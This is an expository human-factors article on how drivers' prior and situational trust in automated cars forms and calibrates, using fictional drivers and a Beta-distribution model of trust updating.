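# Learned Trust and Situational Trust in Automated Driving: How Earlier Trust Affects Drivers' Calibration to System Performance

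## Trust, reliance and reliability when a car drives itself

Trust in automated driving is a topic in human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It covers how strongly people believe a car can drive itself, where that belief comes from, and how it affects what they do. No car can yet drive itself everywhere, so someone often has to judge when to let the car drive and when to step in. People base that judgement partly on what they see the car do and partly on what they thought of it before they got in.

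Suppose Ruth and Tom borrow the same car on different days and drive it down the same motorway. The car can steer, brake and watch the traffic without help, provided that the lane lines are visible. Ruth has spent months reading enthusiastic reviews by owners, while Tom has seen a video of a similar car hitting a parked lorry. After a few miles the lane lines fade, and the car stays in its lane by following the vehicle ahead and a digital map until the lines return. Ruth doesn't look up from her phone, but Tom grabs the wheel. Further on, the lines fade again for longer, and the car sounds a chime to signal that the driver must take over. Tom is still steering, but Ruth needs several seconds to work out what the chime means.

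Ruth and Tom are fictional, but the two patches of faded paint come from a worked example in SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that classifies driving automation. The car behaved identically for both, but Tom stepped in where it needed no help, and Ruth was slow to step in where it did. How they will behave by the twentieth drive is an open question. Experience with the car may bring them to the same opinion, so that the reviews and the video stop mattering. Or they may come to report the same level of trust while Tom still keeps his hands near the wheel.

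### What the driver has to do

How much harm a wrong belief can do depends on what the person still has to do while the car is driving. SAE's standard has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (the car can drive anywhere a person could), and most research on trust concerns the middle of that range. A level describes the feature in use, not the vehicle, so the same car can run a Level 1 cruise control on the way to the motorway and a Level 3 traffic-jam system once it gets there.

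At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises constantly, ready to steer or brake without being prompted. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a handout from a public-education campaign, tells people that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". Drivers who stop watching are still driving, and are doing so negligently. As these systems improve, drivers feel less as if they are driving. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a system that can take a car through city streets for a whole journey. Mercedes still classes it as Level 2, so the driver has to pay attention and keep hold of the wheel.

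At Level 3, the car does all of the driving within set conditions, and the person may stop watching the road. A chart from SAE International (2021) states the person's remaining duty: "When the feature requests, you must drive." SAE calls this takeover request a "request to intervene". The car keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request, and in that time the person has to put down the phone, look up, understand the scene and take control. SAE compares this readiness to noticing a fire alarm without having monitored it. The person must also react to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre, even if the car gives no signal. If nobody responds to a request, the car may stop in its lane.

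Few private drivers have had a chance to get used to Level 3. BMW began offering it on the 7 Series in March 2024 for an extra €6,000. The system let drivers turn to other activities on motorways at up to 60 km/h. *Autonomous Driving*, a heise news report from February 2026, reports that BMW has dropped the option from the revised model, citing weak demand, and that Mercedes had already retreated from its own version. Other makers are still working towards Level 3. *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Volkswagen has begun tests on public roads in Hefei, under a permit that does not let it sell such cars.

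At Level 4 the people on board are passengers. The car drives itself only within certain limits, such as one mapped city, but it can bring itself to a safe stop when it reaches those limits or something breaks. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation* (Božović, 2026) uses Waymo's robotaxis as the current example. A Level 4 car may invite someone to drive, but SAE does not count that as a request to intervene, because the car does not need anyone to respond.

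An automated car may ask the driver to take over because it has malfunctioned or because it has reached a limit of its design. SAE uses the term "system failure" only for malfunctions, which are faults that stop the system from working as its designers intended. An example is a radar sensor that no longer detects objects reliably. A traffic-jam system that hands over to the driver at a crash scene has reached a design limit, because it wasn't designed to steer around wreckage. The car that lost its lane lines had also reached a design limit. Both kinds of problem can produce the same chime and leave the same few seconds to take over, so the driver may be unable to tell which occurred.

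A driver should draw different lessons from the two, though. A radar fault is a reason to think the car less dependable than before, but a system that hands over control at a crash scene is working as intended, and a driver who loses trust because of it may end up trusting the car less than it deserves. With driver support systems, the driver may instead trust the car too much, because the system can reach a limit without any signal. In one of SAE's examples, adaptive cruise control (which matches the car's speed to the vehicle ahead) lets the gap shrink in a bend, and the driver has to notice and brake.

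### An attitude, an action and a track record

*Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) traces the field's most widely used definition of trust to *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which defines it as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Ruth's goal is to get home while answering messages. She cannot be sure that the car will manage the next bend, and it could hurt her if it does not. Someone sitting in a parked car does not need to trust it, because nothing is at stake.

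Hardly anyone who uses a self-driving car knows in detail how it works. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides people when complexity and surprises prevent full understanding. Researchers divide trust into a general disposition towards machines, what a person has learned about a particular system, and a judgement about the current situation.

Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the system in control, looking away or taking back the wheel. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not guarantee it. According to Walker and colleagues, trust combines with other attitudes to form an intention to rely, and workload, time pressure and other circumstances then affect whether the person acts on it. An exhausted driver at midnight may leave a car she distrusts in control because her own driving seems worse, while someone who trusts the car completely may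 drive by hand because he likes driving. Reliance also comes in degrees. Lee and See describe it as switching automation on or off, but acknowledge that this is a simplification. Tom could have left the system on and kept his eyes on the road, relying on it much less than Ruth did but still considerably.

Reliability is how often the car's system handles the situations it meets without failing, and it stays the same whatever Ruth and Tom think. But people can disagree about what counts as a failure. An engineer would count a well-timed takeover request as a success, while a commuter who wanted to finish a chapter might count it as a failure. A statement that a car was "90 per cent reliable" therefore means little until the experimenter explains what happened in the other 10 per cent.

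Calibration is the match between a driver's trust and the system's real capability, and also the process by which trust moves towards that match. High trust is not the aim, though Walker and colleagues complain that some researchers still pursue it regardless of the technology. A driver can have well-calibrated trust in a poor system by expecting little of it. One of their examples of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take over because she expects a takeover request soon. Calibration can also vary between situations. A driver who has only used a system on wide motorway curves may judge it well there but not know how it behaves at roadworks. For this reason, Walker and colleagues would measure experience by the number of different situations a driver has met rather than by distance or hours.

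Overtrust is more trust than the system's capability warrants, and undertrust is less. Both are attitudes, and Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, named the corresponding behaviours misuse and disuse, which they distinguished from use. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead to failures of monitoring. Lee and See add that people who misuse a system unintentionally violate its critical assumptions. For example, a Level 2 system depends on the driver to supervise it, and a driver who looks down at a phone has stopped doing so. Disuse is rejecting automation that could have helped. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001), in *A Framework of Automation Use*, summarised earlier research as showing that people often misuse and disuse automation.

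Misuse does not prove overtrust, nor does disuse prove undertrust, although some of the literature uses the terms in each pair interchangeably. The exhausted driver at midnight, for example, may be misusing a car that she does not trust at all.

Whether overtrust or undertrust is the greater risk depends on the level of automation. Walker and colleagues argue that overtrust is the serious danger at the lower levels, where the system depends on a person's supervision. At Level 4 a passenger has nothing to supervise, so the more likely problem is that people refuse a service that would have driven them safely. Level 3 falls between these cases, because a driver may properly hand over the whole task and look away but must still be able to take over within seconds. SAE seems to place the danger of overtrust at similar levels, since it considers driver-monitoring technology useful mainly at Levels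 2 and 3.

### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly. Researchers either ask people about it or infer it from what they do, and the two approaches can disagree.

Researchers usually ask drivers about trust with a general questionnaire. The best known is the Trust in Automation scale, published by Jian and colleagues in 2000, which scores trust in a system as a whole. Researchers can check whether the answers to its several items are consistent, and they can repeat the scale to track changes over weeks. In an on-road study that Walker and colleagues describe, 15 people new to adaptive cruise control drove a set route ten times in two months. Their scores on Jian's scale rose steeply after the first session and levelled off after the fifth.

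However, a rising trust score does not show that drivers understand the car better. The same research found that limits drivers never met on the road dropped out of their mental models (their understanding of what the system could do), and that trust could hold steady even as this knowledge got worse. Researchers also disagree about what such scales measure. Jian and colleagues treat distrust as the low end of trust, while others think it is a separate dimension. Walker and colleagues lean towards a single dimension, and suspect that the apparent second one is often a side effect of how people respond to negatively worded questions.

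A general score also averages over the different parts of a drive. Tom might trust the car on a clear stretch and not at all where the paint is worn, and one number would hide the difference. The Situational Trust Scale for Automated Driving has six items about a particular situation, so it can detect a drop in trust at the faded lines that a questionnaire at the end of the drive would blur. However, its answers apply to that situation, and a researcher cannot assume that they hold for the next drive.

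To track trust from minute to minute, experimenters often ask drivers for a single rating at intervals during the drive. This is quick enough to catch a dip in trust after a takeover request and the recovery that follows. But experimenters can't tell from one number what the driver had in mind, and they have no other items to check it against. One driver may be rating the car's steering and another how relaxed they feel. Walker and colleagues would use single ratings only when there is no alternative, and would want follow-up studies to support the result. Asking repeatedly may also make drivers think about trust more than they otherwise would.

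An eye tracker lets researchers gauge trust without interrupting drivers to ask about it. It records how often and for how long they look at the road. In work that Walker and colleagues review, Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' single ratings of trust and how often they monitored the drive. This supports using gaze as an indicator of trust, although a single glance does not show how much a driver trusts the car.

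A driver may look away from the road because she trusts the car, because she is bored, or because she is absorbed in a task the experimenter gave her. Drivers without automation often look away to tune the radio or adjust the heating, and under SAE's standard, monitoring the road does not require looking at it continuously. A driver who distrusts the system may also look away to check on the dashboard display that it is still on. Looking at the road is no easier to interpret, since a driver can stare ahead while thinking about something else. The level of automation also matters, because a long look at a phone is misuse at Level 2 and normal use at Level 3. But if two groups drive the same route with the same task and one looks up half as often, a difference in trust becomes a more plausible explanation.

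Takeover behaviour is the measure closest to what safety depends on. Researchers record whether drivers take control without a request, how quickly they respond to one, and how well they then drive. An unprompted takeover like Tom's at the first patch of worn paint is fairly good evidence of undertrust, if the car was driving adequately and he had no other reason to take control. A prompt response to a takeover request is much weaker evidence about trust, because drivers should respond whether or not they trust the car. Slow responses are the hardest to interpret. Researchers often attribute them to overtrust, but a driver can also be slow because she was engrossed in another task or because the traffic was hard to make sense of. A whole drive may also yield only two or three takeovers per person. Experiments with repeated decisions can collect many more observations by counting how often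 people agree with an automated system and how often they switch their own answer to match it.

Because each method has different weaknesses, Walker and colleagues recommend combining them, for instance a questionnaire with eye tracking. But even a good combination measures only the driver's trust, and calibration also depends on what the car can do. Five out of seven on a trust scale can be too high for one car and too low for another, so a study also needs an independent account of what the car could do in each situation. Without one, an experimenter could establish that Ruth trusts the car more than Tom does, but not whose trust better matches the car's abilities. Such an account is hard to provide because researchers have not agreed on when a situation begins and ends for a driver, or on when two situations count as the same.

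## Dispositional, learned and situational trust

A low score on a trust scale shows how strongly Tom distrusts the car, but not why. He may be wary of all machines, he may be wary of this car because of the video he saw, or he may distrust it only where the lane markings are worn. Twenty good drives could change an opinion based on one video, but they might not change a lifelong wariness of machines, and no number of drives on freshly painted roads would remove a worry about worn markings.

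Dividing trust into layers separates these possibilities. Researchers took the idea from work on trust between people.

### From business partners to machines

Dibben (1997) described three layers of trust in *Exploring Interpersonal Trust in the Small Business*, a study of entrepreneurs and the people they dealt with. Basic trust, a term he took from Stephen Marsh, is how trusting a person is by disposition. General trust is trust in a particular person, and situational trust is trust in that person under certain circumstances. A baker might trust her flour supplier in general but not trust him to deliver on Christmas Eve.

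A person's disposition guides how she treats a stranger, but it matters less once she has formed an opinion of him. That opinion is "the experience borne of a collection of past situational trusts", so the baker's view of her supplier comes from all the mornings she waited for a delivery.

Marsh represented trust as a number so that software agents could work out whether to cooperate with one another. The scale runs from −1, for complete distrust, to just below +1. He excluded +1 because someone who trusts blindly has not considered the matter. To estimate situational trust, he multiplied an agent's general trust in its partner by the usefulness and importance of the situation. For example, general trust of 0.6, usefulness of 0.5 and importance of 0.8 give situational trust of 0.24. The formula gives the wrong result when two of the numbers are negative, because distrust of a partner in a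 harmful situation then comes out as trust. Because the formula includes general trust, nobody using it should expect general and situational trust to vary independently.

Walker and colleagues credit Marsh and Dibben with the three-layer scheme that researchers now apply to machines. Most studies cite the version in Hoff and Bashir's (2015) review. The review covered 127 experiments, reported in 101 papers from January 2002 to June 2013, in which people used an automated system to achieve a goal and the experimenters related trust, or behaviour connected with it, to another variable. Hoff and Bashir sorted the causes of variation in trust into three groups, which became dispositional, situational and learned trust.

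Many studies of automated driving have adopted Hoff and Bashir's model, although it was not designed for cars. The model sorts the causes of trust into three groups, but this does not show that people hold three kinds of trust. All three groups could affect a single level of trust, just as infections, drugs and heatstroke can all raise a patient's temperature.

### What each layer covers

Dispositional trust is a person's overall tendency to trust automation, "independent of context or a specific system" (Hoff and Bashir, quoted in Miller, Kraus and colleagues' *More Than a Feeling*, 2021). People with high dispositional trust are more willing than most to trust a car, a lift or an automatic checkout. Walker and colleagues call it a stable trait and list age, gender, culture and personality among its influences. Miller and colleagues say it also develops from a person's history with technology,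 so years of using machines that work or break down can change it, though a single drive should have very little effect.

Learned trust is trust in a particular system. Initial learned trust is the trust a driver has before the present use, based on reviews, advertising, the owner's manual, friends or past experience. Walker and colleagues describe 15 drivers new to adaptive cruise control who had read the relevant part of the manual, so they had expectations of the system before they first used it. According to *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022), a good reputation can raise this early trust, while experts in the task that the machine has taken over may start with less. For example, a driving instructor might initially trust an automated car less than her pupils do.

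Once the driver is using the system, her opinion of it becomes dynamic learned trust, which she updates as she sees what the car does. This trust concerns the car's behaviour in general and builds gradually over many situations.

Situational trust is a driver's trust in the system in a particular situation at a particular time. It depends on the manoeuvre, the weather, the light, the road and the driver's state. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) uses Hoff and Bashir's list of influences, which includes mood, workload, attention and task difficulty. A driver's age is therefore part of their disposition, while a passing headache is part of the situation.

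Prior trust is the trust a driver brings to a drive, made up of her dispositional trust and her initial learned trust. It changes from one drive to the next. Suppose Ruth first uses the car on Monday, knowing it only from reviews. Walker and colleagues point out that at first use, a driver's dynamic learned trust equals her initial learned trust, because nothing has happened yet to change it. By the evening, an hour of motorway driving and one muddled takeover have changed Ruth's dynamic learned trust. On Tuesday, her initial learned trust is the level she ended Monday with, adjusted for anything she heard about the car overnight.

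"Initial" and "dynamic" therefore describe the same opinion at different times. Walker and colleagues use "initial" only for the period before a driver has any contact with the system. The wider usage, in which every drive has its own initial level, is more convenient for studying a driver's twentieth drive, because the initial level then includes the effects of the previous nineteen.

### How trust changes during a drive

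Hoff and Bashir's layers describe kinds of trust but not how a driver moves from one to another. Johannes Kraus and colleagues at Ulm University modeled this process by combining the layers with Lee and See's earlier theory. In that theory, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes reliance, and the results of relying on the system in turn affect trust.

For Tom, the process starts with the video, which leads him to believe that the car fails to detect stationary objects. His disposition affects how much weight he gives this belief, and together they produce his initial learned trust. Other beliefs might concern how predictable or competent the car is. Miller and colleagues, who use a later version of the model, sort the evidence behind such beliefs into five types: the system's reputation, its purpose, how it works, how well it performs and what it looks like.

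Once the car is moving, Tom compares its behaviour and the information on its display with what he expected. If they match his expectations, his trust stays about the same. The more they differ, the more his trust changes. His new level of trust influences whether he relies on the car or takes the wheel. That decision affects what the car does next, which he again compares with his expectations. Trust can fall or rise through this process. In the Ulm group's own simulator drives, it fell after a malfunction and recovered as the car continued to work.

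In the model, personality and existing beliefs also affect how a driver interprets the evidence each time through the loop. Prior trust can therefore influence both how much trust Tom starts with and what he thinks he has seen.

Whether Ruth and Tom end up agreeing could depend on that second role. The model is a diagram without equations, but invented numbers can show the difference. Suppose Ruth's trust starts at 80 out of 100 and Tom's at 40, and a trust of 70 would match the car's performance. Suppose also that each stretch of worn paint closes a fifth of the gap between a driver's trust and the level that matches the performance they perceive. If both perceive the performance accurately, after ten stretches Ruth's trust is about 71 and Tom's about 67, and the reviews and the video have little remaining effect. But if Tom mistakes every small wobble for a near miss, he may perceive performance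 that warrants a trust of only 55. His trust is then about 53 after ten stretches, and it will never rise above 55 however long he drives.

The later version of the model has no separate layer for situational trust. Miller and colleagues list only disposition (which they call propensity to trust), initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust, and they treat the circumstances of the moment as influences on the process. That choice is defensible, but it leaves the model that explains the most about how drivers learn less able than the others to explain why Ruth might trust the car at noon and not at midnight.

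### Four awkward cases

Ruth has come to trust the car after months of clear weather. One morning she drives it into fog, puts her phone down and watches the road. If her trust returns to its old level when the fog lifts, only her situational trust has changed. If the car brakes smoothly in the fog for a lorry she had not seen, she may come out with a higher opinion of it, which is a change in learned trust. Walker and colleagues say that learned trust develops through situational trust in this way, but nobody has specified when one becomes the other. The distinction is also unclear if Ruth had already read in the manual that the cameras work badly in fog. One researcher could say that her situational trust fell, and another that she applied the same learned trust as before, which already included an exception for fog. The definitions do not settle which interpretation is right.

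The boundary between dispositional trust and initial learned trust is one of degree. *The future of mobility-as-a-service*, a study of how trust carries over between kinds of automated vehicle, describes propensity to trust as what determines trust before a person knows anything about the other party. A driver who rents a car of a make she has never driven or read about is close to that position, but she has probably driven other cars that steer themselves. Any trust she transfers from them is not purely dispositional, because it came from particular systems, but it isn't knowledge of this system either. It could be called initial learned trust, which allows for past experience. However, generalising from ten makes to an eleventh is very similar to what people with a trusting disposition do, and Miller and colleagues trace that disposition partly to a person's history with technology.

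After a software update, it can be unclear whether a familiar car is still the same system. Suppose the update changed how the car follows a lane, and its owner has months of experience with the old version. If the car counts as the same system, her dynamic learned trust carries over and may now be wrong. If it counts as a new one, her experience is only background to a new initial trust. She may feel no different in either case, especially if she doesn't know about the update, but the change in the car's capability has changed how well her trust is calibrated.

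Even if she does know, she may not confine her doubts to the part that changed. *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez et al., 2022) describes it as unresolved whether people distinguish between the automated parts of a product or treat them as one. A driver who lost trust only in the cruise control after it failed would show what the paper calls component-specific trust, which a questionnaire about "the car" could not detect.

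The fourth case is a nervous person who has read good reviews. The reviews should give her plenty of initial learned trust, but in *Scared to Trust?*, Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2020) found that people who were more anxious before a first drive in a simulated automated car trusted it less afterwards. People with low self-esteem or little confidence in their own abilities also trusted it less, and anxiety mediated this link.

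Her nervousness thus involves every layer. A lasting trait makes her anxious on the day, and that anxiety, a passing state that Hoff and Bashir would place under situational trust, lowers her opinion of the car. In Miller and colleagues' experiment with a household robot, the correlation between anxiety and trust weakened from −0.59 before people interacted with the robot to −0.36 and then −0.31 as they got used to it. If the nervous driver calms down in the same way, her score for learned trust may rise without her having learned anything about the car's abilities, a change that the scheme doesn't clearly name.

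### Evidence for a separate disposition

Dispositional trust is a useful concept only if it differs from a driver's first opinion of the car. In 2008, Merritt and Ilgen compared it with history-based trust, which comes from experience of a particular machine. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with the help of an automated aid, and asked the same six questions about trust at different times. The early and late answers were related to other variables in different ways, which suggests that the questions did not measure the same thing throughout. As *Trusting Robocop* describes the pattern, disposition and extraversion were related to trust mainly early on, before people had much else to base it on.

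This fits Dibben's rule that disposition matters less once a person has formed an opinion. A more modest explanation is that people have a single attitude and base it on different evidence as time passes. Checking luggage images also differs from sitting in a moving car, where a mistake could hurt the person judging the machine.

*What's Driving Me?*, from the Ulm group, tries to explain trust in automated driving with a three-level model of personality. The bottom level contains extraversion, neuroticism and self-esteem. The middle level contains a liking for technology and trust in other people, and the top level contains the propensity to trust automation and how acceptable a person finds automated driving in advance. The model accounted for a large share of the differences in dynamic learned trust in two samples, which makes a chance result less likely. But part of this result may come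 from the top level, because finding automated driving acceptable in advance is already an opinion about the technology. It is therefore closer to initial learned trust than to a general disposition towards machines.

Miller and colleagues measured the layers of trust in sequence. Their 28 participants watched a demonstration of a humanoid robot, then rated their trust in it before it drove towards them and after each of its two approaches. Propensity to trust automation correlated at 0.42 with initial learned trust and at 0.40 with trust after the first approach. After the second approach the correlation was 0.20, too low to distinguish from zero in a sample that small. Disposition seemed to affect trust after the first approach through initial learned trust, which is consistent with the Ulm model.

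These numbers are rough because the study had only 28 participants. With a sample that size, a correlation of 0.42 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.69. The two approaches also came back to back, so the study covers only minutes of experience.

The experimenters also measured behaviour by having participants tell the robot to stop when they began to feel uncomfortable. On average, participants stopped it about 35 centimetres away the first time and 19 centimetres away the second. None of the trust scores was reliably correlated with these distances. The evidence for a separate disposition therefore comes mostly from what people say about their trust, and the disposition's influence on their answers could fade while its influence on their behaviour remained, or the reverse.

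### Whether the layers can be told apart

Walker and colleagues, several of whom have used versions of Hoff and Bashir's model, argue that it does not clearly distinguish situational from learned trust, and that researchers interpret the terms differently or use them interchangeably. For example, *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* combines the names of two layers in its title. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* includes the development of trust in the current system under situational trust, although most authors would call that dynamic learned trust.

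Two papers can even label the same result differently. *Scared to Trust?* presents the trust people reported after their simulated drive as initial learned trust. A year later, Miller and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, cited that finding as evidence about dynamic learned trust. *What's Driving Me?* also calls the middle level of personality "situational", although it consists of lasting traits.

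Researchers also disagree about which influences belong to which kind of trust. Hoff and Bashir count mood and attention, which are internal to the driver, as influences on situational trust. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, nevertheless read Hoff and Bashir as linking situational trust to external factors such as the task, and dispositional trust to internal ones such as age. The object of dispositional trust is also unclear, since someone could easily trust most people but distrust all machines. Miller and colleagues asked people whether they usually trust automated technology until they have a reason not to, while Pearson et al. (2016) studied dispositional trust as an influence on trust in a source of information, either a person or a machine.

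Better labelling would fix some of this, but the measurements are also a problem. In Miller and colleagues' data, initial learned trust correlated at 0.79 with dynamic learned trust after the first approach, and a standard correction for measurement error in both scores raises the figure to about 0.95. People who trusted the robot more than others did beforehand almost always did so afterwards too. On these figures, the questionnaire measured nearly the same thing both times, although Miller and colleagues took their results as support for distinguishing the layers.

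Using a different questionnaire for each layer doesn't solve the problem. In *Remotely seeing is believing*, Jin, Xiao and Hyde (2026) took this approach with about 80 people who watched videos of automated vehicles and other machines performing well or badly. They used an existing scale for dispositional trust. For learned trust, they followed Lee and See and wrote questions about how well the system performs, how it works and what it is for. They drew on the same three topics for the questions they asked during the videos. Two sets of questions on the same topics are likely to get similar answers even if the layers differ. They also define learned trust as coming from direct experience of a system, although their participants only watched videos. Under Hoff and Bashir's scheme, as the Ulm group uses it, a video seen before the first drive contributes to initial learned trust.

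Researchers can instead label trust by when they measure it. Some schemes distinguish initial, ongoing and post-task trust, and Jin and colleagues cite advice to measure trust before, during and after use. It is clear whether Tom answered a question before or after his drive, but the timing doesn't show what his answer is about. His initial score would combine his wariness of machines with his memory of the video, and his ongoing score would combine his opinion of the car with his reaction to the road markings. His post-task score for Monday would also make up most of his initial score for Tuesday.

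Walker and colleagues propose a simpler division that groups dispositional and initial learned trust as expectations, and situational and dynamic learned trust as calibration. This avoids having to decide when Ruth's reaction to the fog became an opinion of the car. However, it also groups a driver's disposition with the car's reputation. These need different remedies, since a manufacturer can correct a misleading review but can do little about a customer's lifelong distrust of machines.

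The best reply to the objection is that the layers are worth distinguishing because different things change them, even if they are not separate things in a driver's head. Dispositional trust should stay much the same when a person moves to a different car. Learned trust should change when she gets new information about the car she is using, and situational trust should change with road conditions and return to its earlier level when they do. On this view, a correlation of 0.95 between initial and dynamic learned trust is not a problem, because they are the same opinion at two times. A high correlation shows that people kept their ranking relative to one another, which can happen even when everyone's trust changes. Average trust in the robot still rose, from 5.10 to 5.34 and then 5.54 on a seven-point scale.

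An experimenter could test this reply by measuring people's dispositional trust before telling them which car they would drive, and then measuring their trust in that car on a clear road, in fog, and on the clear road again. If trust dropped in the fog, the part of the drop that disappeared when the fog cleared would be situational, and any change that remained would be learned. She would have to test them again on another day to see whether that change lasted into the next drive.

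## How earlier trust could distort a driver's judgement of the car

Ruth's reviews and Tom's video would matter little if a few drives were enough to replace them. They matter more if they change what Ruth and Tom make of those drives. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* makes a claim of this kind: if learned trust does not fit the system's performance, "automation bias can occur". The reasoning behind that claim takes several steps:

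1. Drivers arrive with some trust or distrust that does not come from this car's performance.
2. That prior trust affects which events they notice, how much weight they give them, or what they do with the system.
3. Experience with the car does not fully correct the effect.
4. So the driver's trust, or the driver's reliance, stays out of line with what the car can do.

Tom could arrive with a wrong opinion and correct it in an afternoon, so each step needs its own support.

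### Trust from before the first mile

A driver may expect a great deal of a car she has never sat in. According to *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, people who have neither watched a machine work nor seen data about it commonly assume that it is perfect, perhaps because they think of what they would gain if it were. Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, the researchers who developed the idea observed that people with a stronger expectation of perfection lost more trust when the automation made errors.

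The expectation has two parts, which the same paper calls high expectations and all-or-none beliefs. An all-or-none belief is that automation either works perfectly or does not work at all. The two parts correlate only weakly, so Ruth could expect the car to handle nearly everything and still trust it after a mistake, while a driver who expects less might stop trusting it after the same mistake. Only all-or-none beliefs predicted how much trust people lost after errors.

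Expecting automation to be perfect can lead drivers to trust it too little as well as too much. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is, and suggests this may be because they expected it to be flawless.

It is also doubtful that most people favour machines in this way. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments on loan decisions, X-rays and industrial processes in which people trusted human support more than technical support. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues told people that their help with a simulated X-ray task came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. People trusted the expert most and the novice least, and they forgave all three about equally after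 failures. People may still have high expectations of machines, since someone can trust an expert more than an AI and expect the AI to be right nearly all the time. But these results make it unsafe to assume that a new driver starts out trusting the car too much.

The argument assumes only that drivers start with an opinion that did not come from this car, whether or not they trust it too much. A better objection is that prior trust often does come from the car's performance, as reported by other people. Ruth's reviewers drove the same model. *TIP* (2023), a paper on trust in teams of people and robots, draws on reputation systems, in which a buyer who has never dealt with a seller learns how trustworthy the seller is from other people's transactions. A buyer who ignored that information would judge sellers less accurately, and a driver who ignored reports from a thousand owners would probably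 judge the car less accurately too.

The objection holds for some prior trust, but second-hand evidence also reflects factors other than this car's performance. The owners may have driven on better roads or with older software. The video reached Tom because it was alarming, and it showed a similar car rather than this one. Prior trust does harm when a driver gives such evidence more weight than it deserves.

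### What earlier trust might change

Earlier trust could first affect what drivers see. If Ruth trusts the car, she may look up less often and miss it drifting towards the barrier. *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention* combined three experiments and found that people who had more trust in how well the automation performed looked at it less. It found no such link for trust based on how the automation works or what it is for.

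As the Ulm model predicts, prior trust could also affect how drivers explain what they see. Ruth might blame a gust of wind for a wobble that Tom takes for a near miss. Prior trust could affect what drivers do, and therefore what they can learn. Tom takes the wheel when the lane markings fade, so he never finds out whether the car would have coped.

One possible result is automation bias, a tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking. It can lead to two kinds of error. A driver makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the car gave no signal, as Ruth would if she didn't notice worn lane lines until the chime. She makes an error of commission when she follows the system against other evidence, for instance by letting the car change lanes although her mirror shows a motorcycle. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust* also applies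 the term to people who wrongly reject the car's decisions, but most researchers would call that disuse. Ruth, but not Tom, is at risk of automation bias in the usual sense.

If prior trust changes what people do, people who trust automation more should also rely on it more. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research that measured both trust and dependence, their term for what people do with the system. They found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) also describe a gap between belief and behaviour.

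A low correlation between trust and reliance across drivers is a serious problem for anyone who wants to predict Ruth's reliance from her trust score. It is less of a problem for the claim that trust changes how she explains a wobble, because her explanation may not show up in any measure of dependence. The correlation could also be low even if a change in one driver's trust changes that driver's behaviour, because other differences between drivers can hide the effect.

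Another result challenges the idea that high prior trust dulls a driver's judgement. In *Individual Differences in the Calibration of Trust in Automation* (2014), 225 people searched 200 X-ray images of luggage for weapons, helped by an automated aid whose reliability varied. Those who expected automation to be trustworthy were more sensitive to both rises and falls in its reliability. If the same holds on the road, Ruth might track the car's performance better than Tom.

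The difference disappeared when the experimenters manipulated what people believed caused the aid's errors. The paper proposes that people who blame an error on something outside the automation learn which situations it handles well. Ruth might conclude that the car struggles with worn paint, while Tom concludes only that it is a bad car. If so, prior trust does affect how drivers weigh evidence, but high trust improves their calibration.

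### Three faults that share a name

Suppose Ruth still trusts the car too much after twenty drives. Researchers might call her biased, but that could mean any of three things.

A driver may be learning correctly but slowly. If she began with a firm opinion of the car, twenty drives may not be enough to change it, even if her reasoning is statistically sound.

A driver who already trusts the car may give more weight to a smooth mile than to a missed hazard. More driving would not correct this bias, because the driver would weigh the new evidence in the same way.

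A driver may also judge the car correctly but still act on her earlier trust. She might sincerely say that the car handles worn lane markings badly, yet reach for her phone out of habit. A trust questionnaire would not reveal the problem, because her answers would be accurate.

### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a simple model that makes the difference between slow learning and unequal weighting exact. They represent a person's trust with a Beta distribution, a curve over the numbers from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two quantities, α and β. These work like running counts of successes and failures, and the predicted level of trust is the mean of the curve:

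trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds *wˢ* to α, and each failure adds *wᶠ* to β. The initial values of α and β represent prior trust.

The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the model. Each event is a stretch of worn paint. Ruth starts with α = 9 and β = 1, as if she had already seen the car handle nine events out of ten, so her trust is 0.90. Tom starts with α = 1 and β = 9, so his is 0.10. The car handles 16 of the first 20 stretches. If every event counts as 1, Ruth's trust becomes (9 + 16) / (10 + 20), or 0.83, and Tom's becomes (1 + 16) / 30, or 0.57. After the car handles 80 of the next 100 stretches, Ruth's trust is 105/130, or 0.81, and Tom's is 97/130, or 0.75.

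Ruth and Tom began 0.80 apart and are now 0.06 apart. After *n* events the gap is 8 / (10 + *n*), so it keeps shrinking towards zero. Both are reasoning correctly from where they started, and they disagree only because they have not yet seen enough events. The best objection to the claim that experience fails to correct prior trust is that a driver who counts accurately will eventually correct it, whatever it was.

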